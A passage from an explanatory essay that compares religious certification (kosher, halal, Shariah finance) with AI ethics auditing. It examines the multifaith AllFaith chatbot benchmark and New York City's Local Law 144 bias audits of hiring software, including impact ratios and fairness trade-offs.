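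Customers do some of the inspecting themselves. Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013) reported that over twelve million Americans bought kosher food because it was kosher, though only 8% of them were religious Jews. Those religious Jews, about a million people, care a great deal about mistakes. Lytton explained in a talk summarised by The Regulatory Review that they often notice problems, report them to the agency and warn their friends. A shopper may spot a dairy ingredient on a packet marked dairy-free, but job applicants rejected by an AI system can seldom make a similar check.

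Fraud remains a bigger danger with meat than with packaged food. Supervising meat is expensive, and a butcher who substitutes ordinary meat can still charge the kosher price. A biscuit factory saves very little by cheating, because it spreads the cost of an inspection over a huge number of packets. In 2013 a private investigator in Los Angeles filmed the owner of a kosher meat shop bringing in boxes while the supervisor was away, and the certifier withdrew its approval. Lytton's account explains well why agencies would want to be careful, but it is weaker evidence of how often they are right, because there is no well-known modern figure to compare with the one for 1925.

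Customers also assume the kosher symbol covers more than the inspector has checked. Food Safety News reports that many buyers take it as a sign of strict food safety, a belief that certifiers and food companies have encouraged. An inspector who looks closely at ingredients and cleaning may well improve hygiene, but salmonella in chicken is not grounds for failing a kosher inspection.

### Halal food: whose rules, and what a laboratory can find

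Halal certification, for food that Islamic law permits, works in much the same way. An agency examines the ingredients, sends inspectors to the factory and licenses a seal. Governments are often more involved than with kosher food. In Indonesia, an inspection body audits the product, religious scholars rule on whether it is halal, and a state agency issues the certificate. Different people therefore decide what is in the food and whether Muslims may eat it. In most AI ethics schemes, the same people establish the facts about a system and judge whether it is acceptable.

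Halal certifiers disagree about some of the rules. In Britain, the Halal Monitoring Committee rejects meat from animals that were stunned before slaughter, while the Halal Food Authority accepts stunning as long as it does not kill the animal. Inspectors from the two agencies can therefore apply their own rules correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same chicken. A Muslim who cares about stunning looks for a particular agency's seal, since the word "halal" alone does not show which rule was applied.

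A laboratory can detect pig DNA in a sausage, but someone has to be present at the slaughter to check that the slaughterman said the required words. In a 2001 Indonesian case, the food company Ajinomoto had switched the bacteria that made its flavour enhancer to a nutrient produced with an enzyme from pigs. The finished powder contained no trace of pig, so testing it would not have revealed the change. Indonesia's council of Muslim scholars learned of the change through inspection of the production process and declared the product forbidden, and the company recalled thousands of tonnes. The country's president, Abdurrahman Wahid, who was also a Muslim scholar, thought the powder was permissible. Inspection had established how the powder was made, but it could not settle whether Muslims should judge the powder by the process or by the finished product.

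### Shariah boards and the screening of shares

Islamic law forbids *riba*, which most scholars take to include all interest on loans. It also forbids earning money from things such as alcohol, pork and gambling. An Islamic bank therefore has a Shariah board, a panel of religious scholars who approve each type of contract before the bank offers it. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setter in Bahrain, requires at least three scholars on a board.

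Shariah auditors then check whether the staff followed the approved contracts. If a customer needs a car, for instance, the bank may buy it and sell it to the customer at a higher price, payable in instalments. The bank must own the car before selling it, which an auditor can check by comparing the dates on two documents. If the bank sold the car first, the board can make it give the profit to charity.

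A bank usually appoints and pays its own Shariah board, so it can look for scholars who will approve what it wants to sell. Some well-known scholars have sat on dozens of boards at once. Kosher agencies face a similar temptation to approve what their clients want to sell, but customers find a financial contract much harder to judge than a list of ingredients. Malaysia reduces the problem by giving a council at its central bank the final say.

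Investors who buy shares face a different difficulty, because almost every large company pays interest on loans or earns it on bank deposits. AAOIFI's standard on shares generally prohibits Muslims from owning shares in such companies, but makes an exception for companies whose main business is permissible and which stay within numerical limits. The table applies these limits to an imaginary software company with a stock-market value of $10 billion and annual income of $2 billion.

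| What the screener measures | AAOIFI limit | The company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-bearing debt, as a share of market value | 30% | $2.4 billion, or 24% | Pass |
| Interest-earning deposits, as a share of market value | 30% | $1.5 billion, or 15% | Pass |
| Impermissible income, as a share of total income | 5% | $80 million, or 4% | Pass |

The $80 million consists of $60 million in interest and $20 million from gambling advertisements. A Muslim may buy the shares but should not keep this part of the earnings. With 500 million shares, the $80 million comes to 16 cents a share, so someone who owns 1,000 shares gives $160 to charity.

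Anyone with the company's accounts can repeat this calculation, but the result can change even if the company's debt does not. If the share price falls by a quarter, the company is worth $7.5 billion and its debt rises to 32% of that, so it fails. Some index providers compare debt with total assets instead and set the limit at one third. If this company has $6 billion in assets, its debt is 40% of them, so it fails that screen even when it passes AAOIFI's.

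Scholars often defend limits of about a third by citing the Prophet Muhammad's saying that a third is a lot. He was answering a man who asked how much of his estate he could give to charity instead of leaving to his family. Islamic law has had authoritative interpreters for well over a thousand years, and they still had to borrow a number from another subject. Ethics committees face a similar problem when they choose between 70% and 80% as a threshold for unfair hiring.

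### Keeping the form and losing the purpose

A common criticism of religious certification is that a product can satisfy every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. The standard example in Islamic finance is *tawarruq*. A customer needs $10,000 in cash. The bank buys $10,000 worth of metal and sells it to the customer for $10,800, payable in a year. The customer immediately sells the metal to someone else for $10,000, usually with the bank acting as agent. The customer now has $10,000 and owes $10,800, as with a loan at 8% interest. Each step is a sale, which Islamic law allows. The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal calls such arrangements "Shari'a arbitrage". In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of scholars from many Muslim countries, ruled against tawarruq when the bank organises it this way, but many Islamic banks kept using it.

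Defenders reply that resemblance to a loan proves nothing. The Qur'an mentions the objection that trade is just like usury, and answers that God has permitted trade and forbidden usury. The form can also make a practical difference, because the price is fixed at the sale and the debt does not grow with compound interest if the customer falls behind. This reply is convincing for the car, because the bank really owns it for a while and bears the loss if someone wrecks it before the sale. It is much less convincing for metal in a warehouse whose ownership changes three times in an afternoon.

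Critics of kosher certification usually object to what the rules leave out. In May 2008 immigration agents raided Agriprocessors in Postville, Iowa, then the largest kosher meat plant in the United States, and arrested nearly 400 workers. Reports of underage workers and dangerous conditions followed. This did not make the meat less kosher, because the dietary laws concern the animal and how it is killed. The Orthodox Union still threatened to withdraw its certification unless the company replaced its management, so a certifier can demand more than the rules require.

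Rabbis from Conservative Judaism proposed a second seal, Magen Tzedek, for kosher food from companies that met written standards on wages, safety, animal welfare and the environment. By 2013 it had not appeared on a single product. The seal lacked the accepted authority and the demand that support ordinary kosher certification. Orthodox groups, whose members are the strictest kosher customers, opposed it, and food companies had little reason to pay for it. The difficulty of checking cannot be the main reason, since auditors check wages and accident records in other industries.

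Another reply to the criticism is that for many observant Jews and Muslims, obeying the law is itself the purpose, whether or not it makes anyone healthier or richer. A kosher inspector then hardly needs an indicator, because the inspector checks nearly the same thing that the customer cares about. This reply doesn't work for an AI ethics certificate, because people want companies to follow rules on AI in the expectation that the rules will protect someone. A certified program that treats people badly has failed even if its maker followed every rule.

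### Which parts of human dignity can an inspector check?

Kosher, halal and Shariah inspectors could start from existing rules about ingredients, acts and contracts, and they had recognised authorities to settle hard cases. Some demands made in the name of human dignity can take the same form. A ban on training AI with private medical records without the patients' consent is a rule about an ingredient. An inspector could check it by tracing the data's origins, although a training set may have far more sources than a biscuit factory has suppliers. A contract can include a right to appeal and to receive compensation.

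Leo's view that people must never leave certain decisions to a machine comes closest to a religious prohibition. In the October speech he named decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. An inspector could check whether an authorised officer approved each name on a list of people to detain. But Leo asked for oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible", and a signature does not show any of those. If the officer approves 600 names in an afternoon, the approvals meet the wording of the rule but probably not its purpose. The inspector could find out more by secretly adding some names that plainly do not belong on the list and counting how many the officer removes. This test would need a safeguard against anyone acting on the added names.

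Other parts of dignity are harder to turn into checkable rules. Leo warned that someone in a border-control database may be "reduced to a mere data point". An inspector can check whether officials listened to the traveller's explanation and how long the interview lasted, but not whether they regarded the traveller as a person. Under the Rome Call's principle of inclusion, everyone should be able to benefit from AI. That depends on the combined effect of many companies and governments, so no inspector could fail a single product for not achieving it.

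The hardest question may be who has the authority to decide what a principle requires when that is unclear. Eleven religions can endorse the word "dignity" without agreeing on who that should be. Kosher and halal agencies live with such disagreements by using different seals, and customers pick the one they trust. That works because customers choose the food they eat. Job applicants bear the consequences of hiring software that the employer chooses, so an applicant who distrusts the certifier cannot simply pick another product.

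No religious body is widely known to certify AI systems against published criteria, or to publish the results of such audits. Some automated investment services have Shariah certificates, but these cover what the service invests in, not whether its software treats people fairly. The AllFaith Benchmark is a multifaith test of chatbots, but it does not certify them.

A closer precedent is the "kosher phone", which a rabbinical committee in Israel has approved for strictly Orthodox Jews since the mid-2000s. The main rule, that the phone must not connect to the internet, is easy to check. The committee also decided which numbers to block, and critics complained that these included helplines for victims of abuse.

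## The AllFaith Benchmark: a multifaith test of chatbots

Four American universities with religious affiliations test chatbots and publish the scores but, unlike the kosher-phone committee, do not approve or ban anything. Their AllFaith Benchmark measures whether chatbots mention religion, favour some faiths over others, and get the facts about a faith right. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI models and track them over time.

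### From Rome to Athens

The idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, according to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed the project's academic lead, the computer scientist David Wingate, on its podcast. In October 2025 Gerrit Gong, one of the Church's apostles, told a summit in Rome that a team was building a tool to test how AI programs portray religion. Deseret News (2025), a Church-owned newspaper, described it as an auditing tool that would check whether a program was "faith faithful", accurate and expert, suitable for children, aware of pluralism, human-centred, multilingual, and resistant to "deluge", a flood of search results that misrepresent a faith.

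The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025) says the American Security Foundation organised the Rome summit. The same foundation organised a summit in Athens, where the universities released their first results on 26 May 2026, the day after the Vatican presented Pope Leo's encyclical. By then they had formed the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), whose members are Brigham Young University (BYU; Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). BYU says it leads the consortium.

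The Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation supported the work. The foundation's executive director, Josh Coates, co-wrote the papers on both tests published in Athens. The testers are therefore independent of the AI companies, but they have a stake in how chatbots treat religion.

BYU Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026) describes three benchmarks, on mentions of religion, conversion and accuracy. The consortium published papers on mentions and conversion in Athens. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that the consortium also released a literature survey there, which found that only 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias dealt with religious bias. Both published tests used English, and neither covered children or deluge.

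### Does the chatbot mention religion?

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, examined whether chatbots bring up religion when asked everyday moral questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after an affair. They call a model's habit of leaving out a relevant perspective "omissive bias."

The AllFaith researchers started with about 838,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share for research. Software extracted 1.2 million possible questions, two AI models cut these to about 1,100, and the AllFaith researchers picked 205. They added 60 questions from Latter-day Saint materials and 78 from Baylor, Notre Dame and a Jewish non-profit called Data Nation, for a total of 343.

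Next, 1,125 American adults each rated ten of the questions. The researchers asked them to imagine each question coming up between two ordinary people and to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), whether they would expect the answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' answers and kept the 150 questions with the biggest mismatch.

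They put each of the 150 questions once to 27 models, with no information about the user. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full marks. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. The published results of this test cover 14 of the 27 models, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, which also gives these figures by topic:

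| Topic | People expected religion in the answer | AI models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is real, but the choice of questions makes it look bigger than it is in the full pool. A chatbot could have matched people's expectations on all 193 discarded questions without improving its score. Luck also played a part, because with only about 33 ratings per question, the share of people expecting religion is uncertain by roughly 17 percentage points either way. Some questions probably reached the final list because their raters happened to be unusually religious.

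Some borderline answers received odd scores. In an example from CEFE-AI (2026), a long answer about happiness earned full marks because the AI judge found a reference to Buddhism in it. Another user regretted a year of mistakes, and GPT-5.4's answer was to apologise to the people they had hurt and perhaps see a therapist, a "spiritual advisor" or a mentor. That answer scored zero, although it would do more than the first to direct a believer towards religious help. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the AI judge's reliability needs more testing.

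One of their main findings is also doubtful. They conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical ones about grief or marriage. *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI assistants as spiritual company, repeats this claim. But the results section of their paper reports higher scores for grief than for ethics or the meaning of life, and the table also shows grief scoring higher than ethics. Deseret News reported a rate of only 3% for existential questions. The two accounts may group the questions differently, but neither pattern is reliable until the researchers reconcile them.

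### Does the chatbot favour some faiths?

In the conversion test, an imaginary user who has belonged to one religion for life feels drawn to another and asks for the chatbot's thoughts. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, used fourteen identities, including atheist and agnostic. That makes 182 possible moves from one identity to another, and testing them on 20 models produced 3,640 answers.

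GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4 came within one point of the human consensus in 88% of comparisons. GPT-5.4's instructions described the task as detecting bias, and the human raters had bias in mind too. The researchers admit that this may have influenced the scores.

For each religion, Israelsen and colleagues subtract the average score for leaving it from the average score for joining it. If a model averages 5 when people want to join and 3 when they want to leave, the religion gets +2. A model that scored 6 on every move, or 2 on every move, would show no asymmetry. The researchers consider both attitudes defensible and look only for unevenness.

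These scores are relative because every move into one religion is also a move out of another, so a model's scores for the fourteen religions add up to zero. Suppose a model gave a neutral 4 to every move except those involving Jehovah's Witnesses, with a 2 for joining them and a 6 for leaving. The Witnesses would get −4, and each of the other thirteen would get about +0.3, although the model had treated those thirteen alike. A religion can therefore appear slightly favoured merely because the model is biased against another.

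That can't explain the whole pattern, because all 20 models favoured Catholicism while they split over most other religions. All 20 disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. Buddhism averaged out as neutral only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the most uneven model. The pattern changed little when the researchers reworded the question for three models and four of the identities.

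It is harder to say whether the unevenness is a fault. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report high psychological costs and that the organisation has a history of failed prophecies. The judge gave this answer a 1. If the warnings are accurate, dropping them would make the chatbot more even-handed but less informative. Israelsen and colleagues point out that religions differ in how much commitment they demand and how open they are to new members, so an asymmetry is not necessarily a bias.

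Wingate has been less cautious in public, telling BYU Magazine that "neutrality ought to be the standard" and saying on the podcast that the target was "zero bias". When the podcast's host asked about Scientology, which many Americans regard as a cult, Wingate replied that an honest chatbot should acknowledge such controversies while also presenting the religion from its own perspective. A chatbot that did this well would probably still sound less encouraging about some religions than others, and the conversion test would record the difference.

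### Does the chatbot get the facts right?

The accuracy test is a multiple-choice exam. According to BYU Magazine, it covers dozens of religions, but the results over time that CEFE-AI has presented come from 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. Larger and newer models generally do better, and AI companies' websites did better than their apps. But *AI and Benchmarks* (Wadsworth, 2026), an account of a webinar with Wingate, reports that scores sometimes fell sharply from one version of a model to the next.

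This is the easiest of the three tests to defend, because a false statement about a religion is a fault whatever one thinks of that religion. An exam can catch mistakes such as the claim that food is kosher because a rabbi has blessed it, which Daniel Feldman, a rabbi at Yeshiva, told the Athens summit he was tired of hearing.

### From what people expect to what a chatbot should do

Both published studies found patterns in chatbots' answers that other researchers can check by asking the same models the same questions. Neither study followed users, and nobody knows yet whether grieving people are worse off when a chatbot doesn't mention prayer, or whether a chatbot's tone has ever changed anyone's religion.

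The survey does not show that more religion would be better, because people often expect things they do not want. The question was also about two ordinary people talking, and someone may welcome a friend's thoughts on God but not a machine's. The typical rating was close to 3, which meant "maybe". Religious respondents expected more religion than others did, although non-religious respondents also gave moderate ratings.

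A view about what chatbots ought to do shaped the test before anyone answered the survey. The AI models that filtered the ChatGPT conversations had instructions to keep a question only if religion "likely SHOULD be part of the answer". That is a sensible way to find questions to which religion is relevant, but it means the benchmark isn't independent evidence that religion belongs in the answers.

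Wingate and colleagues reply that they don't want religion in every answer. They want calibration, meaning that a chatbot should recognise when religion is relevant, offer it as one possibility, and perhaps ask whether the user wants it. In the podcast, Wingate suggested ending an answer with one sentence offering to explore religious perspectives, which a user who wasn't interested could easily ignore.

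The benchmark's score does not measure calibration, though. A mention counts as a success on all 150 questions, so a chatbot that recommended prayer in every reply would score 100%. So would a chatbot whose developer added Wingate's sentence to every reply. To test calibration, the researchers would need to add questions where most people expect no religion, and deduct marks when a chatbot brings it up anyway. They already have a better measure than the headline score in the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour across all 343 questions. It was only 0.257, and a chatbot could not raise it by mentioning religion every time.

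Even a chatbot that matched the averages could misjudge individual users. If it mentioned religion in a random 59% of its answers about grief, it would often suggest prayer to an atheist and leave it out for a Catholic. It would do better to ask the user or use what it already knows about them. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), a Christian test of 46 models, found that adding "according to Christianity" to a question changed the models' ethics scores significantly. The omission of religion that CEFE-AI measured may therefore be a default that users can change with a few words.

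Other researchers worry about the opposite fault, mentioning religion where it does not belong. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, treats religious framing as a form of bias in contexts that ought to stay neutral. Advice about grief differs from advice about a pension, but the comparison shows why a benchmark needs to penalise such mentions.

The case for changing the default is still reasonable. A chatbot that suggests a therapist, a friend and a teacher, but never a rabbi or an imam, isn't neutral about where people should look for help. Wingate also hopes that chatbots will send lonely people to a religious community instead of keeping them talking to a machine. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. They would like companies to adopt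 a deliberate policy, and Wingate would accept one he disagreed with. Companies could adopt such a policy without agreeing that the survey shows what it should be.

### Whose religion?

All the survey's respondents lived in the United States, and their average age was 50. In the final benchmark, 41 questions came from religious contributors rather than from ChatGPT users. Of these, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, 7 from Baylor, 5 from Jewish contributors and 3 from Notre Dame. None came from a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation. Yet Islam accounts for 45% of the roughly 70 million religion-related requests ChatGPT receives each week, and Christianity for 34%, according to an OpenAI analysis described in Christianity Daily's *Islam Accounts for 45% of ChatGPT’s Religion-Related Requests, Christianity 34%* (2026).

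The conversion test includes Sunni and Shia Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism and Sikhism, but none of the founding universities belongs to those traditions, so their followers had much less say in what counts as a fault. Wingate told the webinar that benchmarks are easier to build for a religion with a clear hierarchy of doctrine than for one with many internal views, such as Hinduism or Buddhism. Wingate wants experts from those traditions to speak for themselves, and the consortium has invited more universities to join.

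The anthropologist Webb Keane raises an objection that new members might not resolve. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), he criticises the assumption that religion is a rule book from which moral principles can be extracted. That assumption comes from scriptural religions, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It distorts faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics, and it leaves out the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which believers live.

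Keane was talking about AI companies, and his objection applies only partly to the AllFaith test of mentions, which just counts references to religion. The judge's instructions give God, moral laws, commandments, prayer, repentance and holy texts as examples of religious ideas and practices. A chatbot might advise a daughter to put her duty to her parents first, and a Hindu family could see this as exactly what its tradition requires. The answer would probably still score zero because it names no religion. Wingate and colleagues concede that a model's answers can agree with religious values without mentioning religion.

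Keane's objection applies more strongly to the accuracy test, because a multiple-choice question needs one right answer. It is easy to write four options for when a temple opened, but much harder to write them for what a festival means to the people who celebrate it.

Even people who share a scripture disagree about what a good answer looks like. Michael Graham, who runs the Christian benchmark, told the same webinar that chatbots too often give each religion 75 to 125 words in an answer that covers them all, which he considers an illusion of religious literacy. He would devote most of the answer to the tradition the user asked about and offer sceptical or comparative views afterwards. An answer that briefly covers every religion would therefore fall short of Graham's standard but earn full marks on AllFaith's test of mentions.

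### What a seal of approval would need

Wingate told the podcast that the benchmarking might one day lead to "a seal of approval" for models that handle religion well. AllFaith already has evidence, a scoring method and assessors from outside the AI companies, but it has no pass mark. If a chatbot mentions religion in 30% of its answers, a certifier would have to decide whether that is too little, too much or about right. For the conversion test, the certifier would also have to decide how large a gap between joining and leaving is acceptable, and which gaps reflect real differences between religions.

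Someone would also need the authority to make those decisions for Muslims, Hindus, Catholics and atheists at once. Wingate imagines religious leaders, psychologists, philosophers and ethicists working out the standard together. They may find that they need several seals, as halal certifiers did. The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore (ICJS, 2026) is already developing a separate benchmark for questions about those three religions.

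The certifier would have to test again whenever a company released a new model. CEFE-AI collected its data between 5 and 19 May 2026. By the time the podcast interviewed Wingate a couple of months later, companies had released new models and he had not yet rerun the benchmark. Since a new version can answer questions about a religion less accurately than the old one, the certifier should specify which version a seal covers, and the seal should expire with that version. The certifier would also need some new, secret questions, because the consortium has released its initial datasets.

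More realistic conversations would help too. Wingate compares the present tests to asking a librarian who knows nothing about you for a book on grief. The consortium plans to study how a chatbot responds when it has information about the user's religion, such as whether a Jewish user gets a good Jewish answer.

An auditor normally gives the auditee a chance to respond to the findings. Wingate said the consortium had not yet approached the AI companies about its results because it wanted to polish the papers first. He said it had, however, given Anthropic some feedback on the document that guides its Claude models. To claim that a seal helped anyone, the consortium would also have to follow some users. It could give half of a group of grieving volunteers a chatbot that offers religious help when it seems relevant, and the other half one that doesn't. Six months later, it could ask them all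 how they were coping.

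## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City makes some employers publish an independent auditor's figures on how their hiring software treats men, women and people of different races. The city began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144 of 2021, in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first of its kind in the world. The main indicator is one percentage divided by another, which makes it much simpler than AllFaith's. Like the AllFaith researchers, the city has set no pass mark, so an employer may publish very poor figures and keep using the software.

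### Which software and which auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give applicants a score, classification or recommendation, if that output "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A program counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

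Suppose two employers use the same program, and both give its score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview. The first gives a written test and an application form 30% each, so the program's score has the most weight and the employer needs an audit. The second gives the written test 45% and the form 15%, so it doesn't need one. A rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether the employer needed an audit.

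The law covers both early screening and final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a particular job or are being considered for promotion. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, confirms that they don't need an audit for software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. If such software invited mostly men, a bias audit of the later screening would not reveal it.

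To count as independent, an auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the software, and during the audit may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no qualification or accreditation, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave many practical choices to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

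The audit must be no more than a year old. The employer must post on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the software. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, though the employer doesn't have to have one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

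### One rate divided by another

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the software advances. The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate among the groups being compared. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men (25%) and 54 of the women (18%). The impact ratio for women is 18/25, or 0.72, and the ratio for men is 1.00 by definition. The auditor calculates ratios the same way for each racial or ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex.

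This calculation comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, under which federal agencies have generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example fall below that threshold. If the software had advanced six more of them, their rate would have been 20% and their ratio exactly 0.80. Because this is a rule of thumb, an employer can still lose a discrimination case with a ratio above 0.80, or defend a method with a lower ratio by showing that it is job-related.

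New York adopted the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but not its 80% threshold. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require any specific action in response to the audit results, though they must still obey anti-discrimination laws. ForHumanity at least requires a company's ethics committee to choose a threshold.

The city's rules include an example with very low ratios, in which an imaginary employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. In the example, 12 of 16 Hispanic men scored above the median but only 3 of 12 Asian women did, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33. The employer could post this result and keep using the software.

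The result would also be hard to interpret, because the 14 groups in that table have between 4 and 20 members each. If the software had decided by coin toss who scored above the median, more often than not at least one group would have had a ratio of 0.33 or lower. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these chance results but can leave small minorities out of the audit's results. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

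### What the ratio misses

Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios of about 1.0 in large groups. It would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants, but it would look excellent in the audit because the ratio doesn't measure whether the software finds good workers.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and DCWP has set no standards for making it. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data, but in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit like that in effect tests a random picker, and would probably give good ratios however the real software behaved.

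The city's measure for scores can also underestimate bias because it counts how many people in each group score above the median but ignores how scores are spread on either side of it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem with theoretical examples in *Local Law 144*. They worked for Holistic AI, a London firm that later produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

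Pooling employers' data can do even more damage. Employers that use the same software may share one audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, as long as each one that has already used the software contributes its own data. The table shows what can happen with two imaginary employers.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.50 |
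| Employer B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 26 of 120 (22%) | 41 of 120 (34%) | 1.58 |

At each employer, a woman is half as likely as a man to advance. But when the two employers' figures are pooled, women advance at a higher rate than men, and the official audit would give women a ratio of 1.00 and men 0.63. This happens because most of the women applied to Employer B, which advances nearly half of its applicants, while most of the men applied to Employer A, which advances fewer than one in ten. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor could reveal it by reporting each employer separately, but the rules don't require that.

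Nobody knows how often pooling has hidden bias, because readers usually can't separate the pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. They also found identical results in reports posted by companies as different as the airline JetBlue and the drug maker Pfizer, and thought these probably came from the same analysis.

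Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and DCWP forbids auditors to use software to guess. Some 83% of the audits lacked this information for at least some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues asked what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. With *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

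selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

If the earlier example also included 100 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 54/400 (13.5%) to 154/400 (38.5%), depending on how many of them were selected. Dividing by the men's 25% gives an impact ratio between 0.54 and 1.54, so a reader could learn very little from the published 0.72. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. Gerchick and colleagues describe this as a worst case. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

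### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

A comment in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". Scores can also differ because applicants in one group more often have a qualification the job requires, such as a nursing licence. Several other fairness measures take qualifications into account, but an employer generally can't satisfy all of them at once, just as COMPAS couldn't satisfy both the measure its maker used and the one ProPublica used.

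Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one version of this result in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published another in 2017. In the table, half of the applicants in one group are qualified, compared with a fifth in the other.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants the software selects | 50 | 20 |
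| Of those, qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

The software is fair by two reasonable measures. Qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups, and the same share of those selected is qualified. But an unqualified applicant from Group X is four times as likely to be selected as one from Group Y. The impact ratio for Group Y is 0.40, far below the 0.80 required by the four-fifths rule.

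The vendor could equalise the treatment of unqualified applicants by letting through 12 more from Group Y. Then only 16 of the 32 people selected from that group would be qualified, so an employer would have good reason to trust those selections less. Chouldechova's equation shows why some such problem has to appear:

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

Here *p* is the share of the group that is qualified (its base rate), *T* is the share of qualified applicants selected, *V* is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and *F* is the share of unqualified applicants selected. If two groups have the same *T* and *V* but different *p*, they must have different *F*, unless everyone the software selects is qualified. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, three conditions can't all hold: a given score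 means the same chance of being qualified in both groups, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A vendor with a low impact ratio could use these results as an excuse, but the results take the base rates as given. If "qualified" means "got good ratings from managers", and the managers underrate women, then part of the difference in base rates is itself discrimination. The city also had a practical reason to choose selection rates, because an auditor can calculate them from the applications alone. The other measures require knowing how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which employers almost never find out. The impact ratio is a reasonable first indicator of where to look for discrimination, but a poor basis for deciding whether it occurred.

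### Narrow audits and broad claims

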